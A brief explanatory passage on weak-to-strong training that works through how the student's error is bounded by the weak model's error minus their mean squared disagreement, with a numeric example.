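The disagreement is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak model's. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from it by 0.05 after training, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student flexible enough to copy the weak model exactly has no disagreement with it, so the guarantee is only that the student's error is no higher than the weak model's.
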